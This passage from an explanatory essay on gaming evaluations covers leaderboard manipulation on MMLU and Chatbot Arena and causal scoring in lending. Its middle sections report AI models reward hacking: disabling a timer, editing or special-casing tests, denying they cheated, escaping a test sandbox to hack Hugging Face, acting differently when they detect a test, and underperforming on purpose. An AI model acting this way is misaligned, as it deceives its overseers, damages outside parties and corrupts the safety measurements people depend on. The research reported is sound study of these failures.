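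If the leaderboard uses the arithmetic mean, the weaker model starts 100 points behind in total and gains 30 for each task its developer trains on, so four tasks are enough to overtake the leader. If it uses the *mean win rate*, the average share of rivals that a model beats, the weaker model starts 500 wins behind. Each task adds 50 wins to its total and takes one from the leader's, so its developer has to train on all ten tasks. Large margins on a few tasks can put a model first under the arithmetic mean, but the mean win rate counts a one-point win the same as a thirty-point win.

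Real leaderboards show the same pattern. For each model, Gordienko and colleagues found the smallest number of tasks that would put it first. On MMLU, with 22 models and 57 subjects, the median was 16 subjects (28 percent) under the arithmetic mean and 44.5 (78 percent) under the mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 4,507 models and 24 tasks, the medians were 13 tasks (54 percent) and 22 (92 percent), respectively.

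These medians cover both weak and strong models. A developer whose model is already near the top, and who has the most to gain from first place, would usually need fewer tasks. Assuming that training on one task doesn't help with others may also overstate how hard cheating is when the tasks are similar. But training on a task's questions won't always take a model to the top. The researchers also prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort can be extremely hard for a computer under the mean win rate, though they accept that a developer may easily find a good enough set on a particular leaderboard.

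A model's rank also seems to depend on who submits it. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Information about a model's contributor explained about 9 percent of the variation relevant to its rank, more than the model's architecture did. Some contributors may have been better at gaming the leaderboard, or they may have built better models.

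### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no fixed set of questions to leak. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site calculates ratings from these votes with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one AI model beats another depends on the gap between their ratings. On the usual scale, a model 100 points ahead wins about 64 percent of the time, and one 20 points ahead wins about 53 percent.

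In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these comparisons. Several of them work at Cohere, which has models on the site, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. They found that certain companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. They attributed 27 private versions tested between January and March 2025 to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. Meta's total was 43 with the inclusion of a separate leaderboard for models that process images. They found no private versions from academic laboratories.

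Like the loan officers who re-entered an application until it passed, a developer who tests many versions can benefit from luck, but can also discover which version voters really prefer. Suppose the measured ratings have a standard error of 10 points, and both the errors and any real differences are normally distributed. The table shows the average gain from choosing the version with the highest measured rating. In the last two columns, the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points.

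| Versions tested | Identical versions: gain from luck | Different versions: real gain | Different versions: gain from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 28 | 7 |
| 27 | 20 | 36 | 9 |

When the versions differ, most of the gain is real, meaning that voters would keep preferring the chosen version. The gain still distorts the comparison with a developer who submits only once. Singh and colleagues show in a simulation that a weaker family of models can rank above a stronger one if only the weaker family's developer can test privately.

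The researchers also tried this on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of a Cohere model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the difference between the two identical copies is ordinary statistical noise because their confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

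LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any provider could submit as many public and private versions as it liked, within the site's capacity, and that large laboratories submit more because they develop more models. But providers could use this option only if they knew about it. Singh and colleagues did not know that other companies were testing several versions until they wrote to the operator about a different problem.

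The missing scores also make the leaderboard hard to check. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, anyone could audit the rankings using publicly released data. But Singh and colleagues could not get the private versions' final scores, so they could not calculate how much Meta or Google had gained.

### The Llama 4 submission

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena. Users were puzzled because they found it worse than some lower-ranked models. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports one explanation, that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users could get.

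The operator said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model (Willison, 2025). It released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review, said it would add the public version to the leaderboard, and promised to update its policies. Branford and Kraft quote a later interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit". By his account, the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

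The voters may have been sincere, but they were rating a model customers didn't have, as if an investor had studied one borrower's file and then bought another borrower's loan. Better statistics would not have caught this, because even an accurate rating from a million votes would have been for the wrong model.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under the April 2026 version, it marks a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. A model must stay available for at least 30 days after launch or lose its place. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it completes the test and publishes the score.

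Fresh votes correct well for luck. In the example with 27 different versions, the chosen version's rating would start 45 points above the developer's average and then fall by about 9 as new votes came in. The other 36 points would remain because voters do prefer that version. Singh and colleagues had asked for stronger measures, including publishing every score and limiting private versions to perhaps three at a time.

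### How easily the rankings change

When many models have similar ratings, a small amount of gaming can move a model up several places. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) studied 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. Reversing three carefully chosen votes, or deleting five, was enough to put a different model first.

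This partly reflects how close the top models were. Basketball rankings have the same weakness. In one based on 109,892 games, reversing 15 results changed the top team. Random changes to the data, by contrast, hardly affected the overall order of the models. Putting one model clearly above another, with no overlap between their confidence intervals, took about 13 times as many altered votes on average. A customer who treats models with overlapping intervals as tied is therefore much harder to mislead, though on several datasets altering fewer than 5 percent of the votes was still enough.

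A model's rank also depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. Suppose models A and B each win half their contests against each other, but A beats C more often than B does. A will rank above B if C is entered, and the two will tie if it isn't. Fleisig and colleagues tested how much a dishonest company could gain from *strategic nomination*, entering extra models to help another one. Using more than 100,000 past votes on 55 models, they found that this tactic could raise a model by up to 15 places, although 1 to 7 was typical. One model rose from 19th to 4th, while others with similar ranks moved much less.

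Dishonest votes equal to about a tenth of the total could raise a model by up to 20 places. A combination of methods could raise one by up to 45. Gains of two or three places took far fewer votes, less than 2 percent of the total for many models.

These are simulations, and they don't show that any company has done this. The figures for strategic nomination also assume that the leaderboard's operators accept ten copies of a model without noticing. But the weakness is in the ranking method, so it affects even leaderboards with honest operators.

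An operator can change the ranking by accident when it retires old models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the site listed only 47 as retired. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing an influential model can rearrange much of the ranking.

### When preparing for a test is product work

The Decoder quotes the operators as saying that if private testing "helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". They have a point, because a company that sells a chat assistant should find out which answers people like and train the model to produce them. Similarly, a developer whose model is poor at mathematics should train it on more mathematical problems, whether or not GSM8K exists. These developers are improving their models, just as Ana improved her finances when she learned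 to budget after seeing her credit score.

The same training can be an improvement for one evaluator and largely gaming for another, because they have different targets. If a customer wants short, pleasant answers to everyday questions, a model tuned on Arena votes is a better product. If an investor treats the ranking as a measure of general ability, the same tuning makes that measure less accurate. Arena's visitors are also not typical of all customers. A sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. Singh and colleagues note that the visitors lean towards software developers, and that the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out many long documents.

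Companies that take part also receive some of these prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the site's data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 percent. Old prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again. In January, 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word.

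To test how much this data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on mixtures that differed only in their share of Arena data. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts, using another AI model as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
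| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Success on Arena prompts more than doubled, while the score on MMLU fell slightly. Transfer to unrewarded measures is one of the three signs of improvement, and by that standard the gain was narrow. But MMLU is a poor measure here because learning to write answers that people prefer shouldn't be expected to teach a model more facts. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model learned a useful narrow skill or a trick. Votes from a different group of people, using prompts from their own work, would be more informative. The ARC and HellaSwag experiment was a better test because it kept the questions and changed only their format. The newer models had a significant lead only in the multiple-choice format, which is strong evidence that much of their advantage came from familiarity with it.

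Later outcomes are harder to observe for AI models than for loans. A lender eventually learns whether each borrower repaid, but nobody keeps a comparable record of whether a model did the job its customer bought it for. New Arena votes cast after a model's release are a partial substitute, but they still measure preferences on the same site. A customer can get better evidence by recording how often each model completes the customer's own tasks and checking whether that rate rises with the public score.

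For AI models, persistence after the reward ends is only a weak sign of real improvement. A borrower may run up new debts once her mortgage is approved, but a trained model doesn't lose a skill because people have stopped quoting the benchmark. The evaluator would have to look at the developer's next models, and a lower score on the old benchmark might only mean that the developer had moved on to more useful work.

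Product work also has to reach the customer. Tuning a model for pleasant conversation is legitimate, and Meta could have released the version it entered on Chatbot Arena as a separately named model. Voters would then have been rating a model that people could use, and customers who wanted a different kind could have chosen another.

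## When the AI model itself games the test

A model can also raise its score in ways that nobody at the developer chose. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, which tests AI models, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a standard calculation. The scoring system timed the program and compared its output with a correct answer. o3's program found and returned the answer that the scoring system had already worked out. It also disabled a function that the timer relied on, so it appeared to run almost instantly.

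In *reward hacking*, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A separate problem is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. This distorts the score if the model behaves differently in the test than in real use.

### How training can teach a model to cheat

Developers train recent models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that scored well. For coding tasks, the grader is often a program that runs tests on the model's code. If a trick passes the tests, training reinforces it. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers began running into this problem as they relied more on reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as software development.

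Hard tasks and weak graders are enough to train a model to cheat if it occasionally tries a shortcut. Suppose a model tries an honest solution in 98 percent of its attempts and a shortcut in the other 2 percent. The honest solution passes 30 percent of the time and the shortcut 90 percent. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to its pass rate, the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts triples every round. Shortcuts rise from 2 percent of attempts to 6, 16, 36, 62 and then 83 percent after five rounds. The shortcut would slowly disappear if the task were easy enough for honest solutions to pass 95 percent of the time. It would also disappear if the grader caught four in five of the shortcuts that now pass, because only 18 percent would then succeed.

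Developers have reason to prevent this, since a coding assistant that fakes its results is a worse product. Anthropic says it is fixing and removing training tasks that reward misbehaviour, but that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score on an outside evaluation. It has learned in training what graders accept, and it carries that habit over to similar tasks. Ana inflates her income because she wants this loan, so she would stop if the lender ignored income. Lowering the stakes of one benchmark, however, would not change a habit the model has already learned elsewhere. A model can also game a benchmark that its developer did not prepare for. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that reward hacking appears in leading models without any overfitting.

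### How often models cheat

Before o3's release, METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of the model's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests this may be because RE-Bench tasks let the model read the whole scoring function, which makes a flaw easier to find, or because the tasks may be harder.

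These rates are probably too low. METR tried two methods to detect cheating by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One looked for suspiciously high scores, and the other used a second AI model as a reviewer. Together they found five cases, only two of which turned up under both methods.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes tasks from two coding benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the written descriptions. In one task, the right answer for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The instructions tell the model to follow the description and to stop and explain if a test is wrong, so any pass shows that the model cheated. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected value, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

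When one test had a wrong answer, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of tasks from real software projects but on only 2.9 percent of short programming problems. The table shows how much the instructions mattered in a second version, where two tests contradicted each other.

| Tasks and instructions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems, loose instructions | up to 92% | over 85% |
| Short problems, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |
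| Software projects, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| The same, with an option to flag the task and quit | 9% | 12% |

A cheating rate therefore depends on the instructions the model was given and is not a fixed trait. It also depends on whether the model can solve the task honestly, because a model that can has less reason to cheat. So the 76 percent does not mean that three-quarters of GPT-5's ordinary coding score came from cheating.

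Rates of gaming in later tests differ widely between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which offered 13 models natural shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, found rates from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for a DeepSeek model. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught all five leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

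The security company Gray Swan published a wider comparison in December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the comparison used 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. Its examples include an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file another team was using, which is perhaps closer to carelessness than cheating.

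In the most serious known case, in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian article on the Gray Swan results, recounts the incident.

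OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, describes a test that OpenAI built afterwards. OpenAI took very difficult hacking challenges and, as bait, planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the bait in 55.4 percent of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the real challenge in 1.3 percent of runs. OpenAI had not trained Astra on this kind of bait, though it had penalised cheating on other tasks.

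### How a model differs from a borrower

Gaming usually costs a borrower something, such as the fee to be added to a stranger's credit card. For a model, a shortcut can take less work than the task, as the one in o3's program did. The response formula would then predict almost unlimited gaming, so the practical limit is the number of loopholes the evaluator has left open. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests from the models cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also lowered their scores on the original tasks.

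Intent is harder to compare. A borrower who states a false income knows that it is false. When METR showed o3 its plan for the fast program and asked whether it followed the user's intention, o3 answered no all ten times. This shows that o3 could classify the plan correctly, but not that anything like a wish to deceive produced it.

An evaluator can correct the score without settling that question, but the answer affects which remedies are likely to work. If a model has misread the task, clearer instructions should help, as they did for GPT-5 on short problems. In one METR task, however, telling o3 to solve the problem as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. Some instructions even increase cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests on impossible computer tasks, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated at a rate of 24.0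 percent under neutral instructions and 31.6 percent when the instructions discouraged cheating.

People seem to cheat less than models on the same tasks. METR pays human experts for high scores and knows of only one who used the kind of trick it saw from models. This comparison slightly understates human cheating, because people have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally use them.

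Borrowers also learn slowly, from friends, websites or a broker, and each has to carry out the trick herself. A model can make thousands of attempts in training, and every copy then has the habits learned there. But developers can retrain a model, which no lender can do to its customers. The drop from 55.4 percent to zero between Sol and Astra suggests how much one generation of training can change.

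### The Volkswagen emissions test

A borrower knows when she is applying for a loan, but she can't just behave well while she applies, because her credit record covers years of payments. A test of an AI model may last only minutes or hours. It is more like a car's emissions test, which is also short and easy to recognise.

Regulators test new cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected the test from signals such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides.

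In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so road driving alone could not easily explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions. For more than a year after the researchers' report came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions. In September 2015, it admitted installing the software, which turned out to be in about 11 million cars worldwide.

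Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but a model may be able to recognise a test without anyone having designed it to. A model that reads closely enough to find a bug in a program can probably also notice that a company's email archive contains only eleven messages, a possible sign that the archive was made for a test.

### How often models recognise a test

One sign that a model recognizes a test is a mention of being evaluated in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Astra before its release. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Astra's rate rose to 50.6 percent at its highest setting.

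A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal activity seems largely to distinguish evaluations from real use. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviewed each test transcript, and a judge decided whether awareness of the test had influenced a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

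More realistic tests are harder to recognise. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to its coding tool, using another AI model to simulate the responses of files and programs. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When a judge model was shown a real and a simulated record and asked to pick the real one, it chose Astra's simulated record 42.6 percent of the time. A rate of 50 percent would mean it could not tell them apart.

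### From recognising a test to behaving differently

A model that recognises a test is gaming it only if it behaves differently as a result. A learner driver knows when she is taking her driving test, and her result is still accurate if she always drives that way. Under Anthropic's written principles, Claude may say that a situation looks like a test but should behave the same either way. OpenAI similarly writes that reasoning about graders or oversight "does not in itself cause harm". To show gaming, an evaluator would have to keep the task the same, change only whether it looks like a test, and find that the model's behaviour changes.

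Most published figures don't meet that standard. Even the 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, which counts only cases where awareness affected a choice, doesn't show how the choice changed. It might include cases where the model merely told the user that a scenario looked artificial. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

OpenAI's replayed tasks provide some evidence against a large effect. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53 percent fewer than Sol's 73. When tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a test were excluded, Astra received about 57 percent fewer flags than Sol. If Astra had looked better only because it spotted the tests, excluding those tasks should have narrowed the gap. However, this check misses cases where a model recognised a test but didn't mention it in its written reasoning, and the number of flags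 is small.

A more direct experiment found an effect in one model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Four days earlier, peralice had written that models often keep cheating even when it is obvious that someone is testing them.

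This is the strongest evidence that a model behaves better when it is told about a test, but it comes from a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The added line might also have worked as a reminder to behave well. Comparing it with a line that asked for honesty without mentioning a benchmark would help separate the two explanations. A model that responds to being told about a test may also not respond the same way when it only suspects it is being tested.

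Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, and it often considered in its reasoning that the whole setting might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the test overstates the danger. AISI had not yet established whether that was so. It noted that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted.

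### Why safety scores are more fragile than capability scores

A *capability score* measures what a model can do, and a *safety score* measures what it tends to do. Cheating can greatly inflate a capability score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and had every run audited. The models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating, and cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold. Because the inflation was so uneven, subtracting the same amount from every score would not restore the ranking the models would have had without cheating.

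An auditor can often repair such a score, because the cheating leaves traces. The models in Kouremetis's study searched the web for published solutions or read files that held the answer, so an auditor can remove those passes and keep the honest ones. METR does the same with the cheats it finds. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that an AI judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases in programming tasks. Recognising the test doesn't undermine the remaining passes, because it doesn't enable a model to solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

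Good behaviour in a safety test leaves no such trace. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, the transcript can look the same as that of a model that always behaves well. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of real tasks, recognises a share r of tests, and always behaves well when it does. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is

m × (1 − r)

A model that misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks but recognises 90 percent of tests, and behaves well in those, will misbehave in only 1 percent of tests. A model that misbehaves in 4 percent of real tasks and never recognises a test will misbehave in 4 percent of tests, so the more dangerous model looks four times safer. Apollo was cautious about Astra for the same reason. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for Sol. But Astra showed so much evaluation awareness,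 and Apollo had so few days to test it, that Apollo concluded low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

Tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, combine features of both kinds. A pass still proves that the model has the skill, but a low score is the reassuring result, and a model could get one by deliberately underperforming. OpenAI reports that Astra can do this undetected when told to.

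Tests for reward hacking are safety tests too, so a model's cheating rate may be low partly because it recognizes that it is being tested. In the Gray Swan comparison, InternetUA reports a cheating rate of only 4.1 percent for Fable 5.2. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most environments of a benchmark built to tempt models. But on an ordinary coding task with a known scoring flaw, the same model moved work outside the part of the program that the test measured and tailored its code to the test data.

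## Do causal features resist manipulation?

One remedy for gaming is to give points only for features that affect the target. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) gives the example of car insurers that charge less to people who have taken a driving course. Many new drivers take the course to get the discount. If it teaches them to drive more safely, the insurer pays fewer claims, and taking the course still predicts fewer accidents even though everyone knows it earns a discount.

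In its strongest form, the proposal is to build the whole score from causal features. If a lender measures everything that affects repayment and gives each feature a weight equal to its effect, borrowers can't raise their scores without becoming safer by the same amount. The lender can then publish the rule, and borrowers can learn from it how to become more likely to repay.

If the lender used causal features, differences in how easily applicants can change them would also no longer mislead it. If Ana gains more points than Ben because she can change a proxy more easily, her extra points are not evidence that she is more likely to repay. If the feature is causal and she has really changed it, she deserves the extra points because her chance of repaying has improved.

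### True and reported values

Income affects repayment, but the lender scores the income written on the form:

income → repayment

income → reported income → score

The reported value of a causal feature is only a proxy for its true value. A borrower who gets a raise becomes more likely to repay and her score improves, whereas overstating her income can improve her score without making her more likely to repay. In the US mortgage data, higher stated incomes were even associated with more missed payments.

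Whether a feature is causal and whether it is easy to fake are therefore separate questions. The table gives a lending example of each combination.

| | Cheap to fake | Costly to fake |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | Income stated without proof | Income confirmed by tax records |
| **Proxy** | Number of text messages sent | How much the length of phone calls varies |

The proxies come from the field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren and colleagues, who paid people to change how they used their phones. Participants changed their texting more readily than their calls, which cost more. They also found complex patterns, such as variation in the length of calls, harder to change than simple averages. Neither texting nor calling is likely to affect whether someone repays a loan, though lenders use such phone data to predict repayment.

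A lender that applied the causal proposal to the features on its forms would keep stated income, which anyone can invent, and drop variation in call length, which few people could fake. To avoid the first mistake, it has to make lying expensive compared with real change. Suppose Ana can raise her reported income by earning more, at a cost of ½c₁t² for t units, or by inventing it, at a cost of ½c₂l² for l units. If each reported unit is worth b points, she earns b/c₁ more and invents b/c₂. The share of the increase that is real is

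c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)

If c₁ is 9 and c₂ is 1, 10 percent of the increase is real. If the lender starts asking for tax records and c₂ rises to 81, the real share is 90 percent. The weight b does not appear in the formula, so giving income less weight would reduce lying and real effort in the same proportion.

### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Even with perfect records, the lender has to know which features are causal. Miller and colleagues prove that nobody can reliably design good incentives without this knowledge. They imagine a program that receives data on a population and on how hard each feature is to change, and either returns a scoring rule that raises the target on average or reports that none exists.

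Suppose we know that savings and punctual payment are directly linked, but not which one affects the other. We specify in the program that punctual payment is the target, that people can change their savings effortlessly, and that changing anything else takes more effort than it's worth. If savings affect punctuality, some rule based on savings will improve punctuality, and the program has to return one. If punctuality affects savings, no change in savings can make anyone more punctual, so the program has to report failure. Either result shows which one affects the other. For a causal diagram with ten links, we would need to run the program ten times.

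Past data often don't settle that direction, so no such program can work from past data alone. The proof assumes that, wherever one feature affects another, people can change the first in some way that raises the average of the second. This is usually reasonable, but it can fail. For example, a risky investment strategy might make borrowers' wealth more variable without changing the average. The proof also leaves out hidden common causes, which are probably the more serious problem for a real lender. Savings and punctuality, for instance, may go together only because cautious people have both.

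A designer can't avoid the question by modelling what each action costs. Several earlier models, including the one Milli and colleagues used to study the social burden, assume that actions cost more the more they raise the target, and cost nothing if they don't raise it. Miller and colleagues prove that constructing such a cost function requires the same causal knowledge. For example, a designer who sets the cost of opening another credit card to zero has already decided that opening one does not make people safer borrowers.

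Miller and colleagues write that these are "not hardness results per se", since an experiment can supply the missing knowledge.

### When rewarding a causal feature does harm

Shavit and colleagues distinguish three purposes a scoring rule may have: getting people to improve the target, predicting it accurately, and learning how much each feature affects it. They show that these goals can conflict when the evaluator cannot see every cause.

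Their example is a car insurer that knows whether a customer owns a car, drives a minivan or has a motorcycle licence, but cannot see how defensively the customer drives. In the example, defensive driving reduces accidents, and so does having the licence, because licence holders know how motorcyclists behave. Owning a car or driving a minivan has no effect in itself, but minivan drivers tend to be careful parents.

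People's actions also have side effects. Someone who buys a new car drives more defensively to protect it, which adds 2 units of safety. Someone who learns to ride a motorcycle gains 1 unit from the knowledge but loses 2 because riding makes them more reckless. The table shows what happens if the insurer rewards each feature.

| Rewarded feature | Effect of the feature itself on safety | Change in safety among people who respond | Use for prediction |
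|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | 0 | +2 | Poor, since existing owners are no safer than before |
| Driving a minivan | 0 | 0 | Good until people buy minivans for the discount |
| Motorcycle licence | +1 | −1 | Poor once people respond |

The licence is the only causal feature the insurer can see, and rewarding it makes the roads more dangerous. The best feature to reward is car ownership, which has no direct effect on accidents. The example is contrived, but the same thing could happen in lending. A borrower might leave a secure salaried job for one that pays commission to raise her documented income. Her income really rises and helps her repay, but she may become a worse risk because the new job is less secure, which the lender's form doesn't record.

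The minivan example shows why prediction is a separate goal. Shavit and colleagues split a rule's prediction error into its error on people as they were before the rule and its error in predicting how their responses change the outcome. This split requires that people's responses be unrelated to what they were like before the rule. Suppose 1,000 minivan drivers each cost the insurer $200 a year less than average. If 250 average drivers buy minivans to get the discount, the average saving across all minivan drivers falls to $160. The insurer might reasonably accept that error, but if 10,000 average drivers did the same, the discount would be nearly useless for prediction.

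Shavit and colleagues write that if the insurer could see all the causes, weights equal to their true effects would serve all three goals. This is right for prediction and for learning the effects, but slightly too strong for improvement. Suppose two features matter equally to safety, but a unit of effort moves the second one twice as far. By the paper's formula, the rule that produces the most improvement gives the second feature four times as much weight. Weights equal to the true effects would still lead people to improve, since every action would change their score by exactly as much as it changed their safety, but the improvement might not be the largest possible.

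### Learning causes from people's responses

An evaluator that does not know which features are causal can change the scoring rule and see what happens. Each new rule is an intervention, because it leads people to change their features for a reason the evaluator controls. Shavit and colleagues use these interventions to get around the problem that Miller and colleagues identified.

Their method for finding the best incentive is fairly simple. Suppose a lender is considering rewards for low card balances, few credit applications and a long stay at the same address. It divides new borrowers at random into four groups. The rule for the first group rewards none of these features, and the rules for the other three each reward a different one. Suppose 88 percent of the first group repay, compared with 90, 88.5 and 88 percent of the others. The gains are 2, 0.5 and 0 percentage points, so the lender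 should weight the three features in the ratio 4:1:0.

This experiment measures the effect of rewarding a feature, including the effects of everything else people do in response, so it doesn't show whether the feature is causal. At the car insurer, it would lead to a rule that rewards car ownership and penalises the motorcycle licence, without anyone measuring defensive driving. Evaluators who only want improvement may not need to know why the rule works, but they would have to repeat the experiment if people found new ways to respond.

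*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) tries to recover the causal effects of features. As Yan and colleagues explain, it treats the scoring rule as an *instrument*, something that changes a feature but has no other connection to the outcome. Suppose a lender increases its reward for savings, and average savings rise by $400 while the default rate falls by 0.8 percentage points. The estimated effect is a drop of 0.2 points per $100. A simple comparison of people with high and low savings might have suggested 0.5 points, because cautious people save more and are more likely to repay. The rule change did not make anyone more cautious, so it gives a more accurate estimate. If borrowers had reported higher savings without saving more, the default rate would not have fallen, and the estimate would have been close to zero.

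These methods do not fit lending very well. A higher score often brings a lower interest rate, which makes a loan easier to repay even if the feature that raised the score has no effect of its own. Shavit and colleagues also assume that the evaluator sees everyone's outcome, but a lender sees repayment only from people it approves, and changing the rule changes who gets approved. A lender could avoid both problems by keeping approvals and interest rates the same during the trial and offering a small cash reward for changing each feature.

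Time is another obstacle. Yan and colleagues' methods can recover a whole causal diagram from people's responses. With ten variables, one method needs ten rounds, and another, which makes weaker assumptions about costs, may need 45. A lender that waited two years for defaults after each round would need 90 years to complete 45 rounds. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that their methods suit decisions whose results arrive quickly, and that scores become less accurate while the evaluator experiments. They also assume that new people arrive in each round, but real borrowers come back and remember the last rule.

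### What a causal-only rule gives up

Björkegren and colleagues object to choosing features by theory, and the causal-only rule is an extreme version of that approach. They call the approach a "dogmatic prior", a fixed belief that the chosen features are impossible to manipulate and that all the others take no effort to manipulate. In practice, people can manipulate most behaviours with some effort. This is a good objection to a lender that trusts stated income, but it is less fair to the strongest form of the proposal, which allows people to change the features because the changes are useful. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation can be desirable in that case, but their own model leaves out features that affect the target, so it cannot reward improvement.

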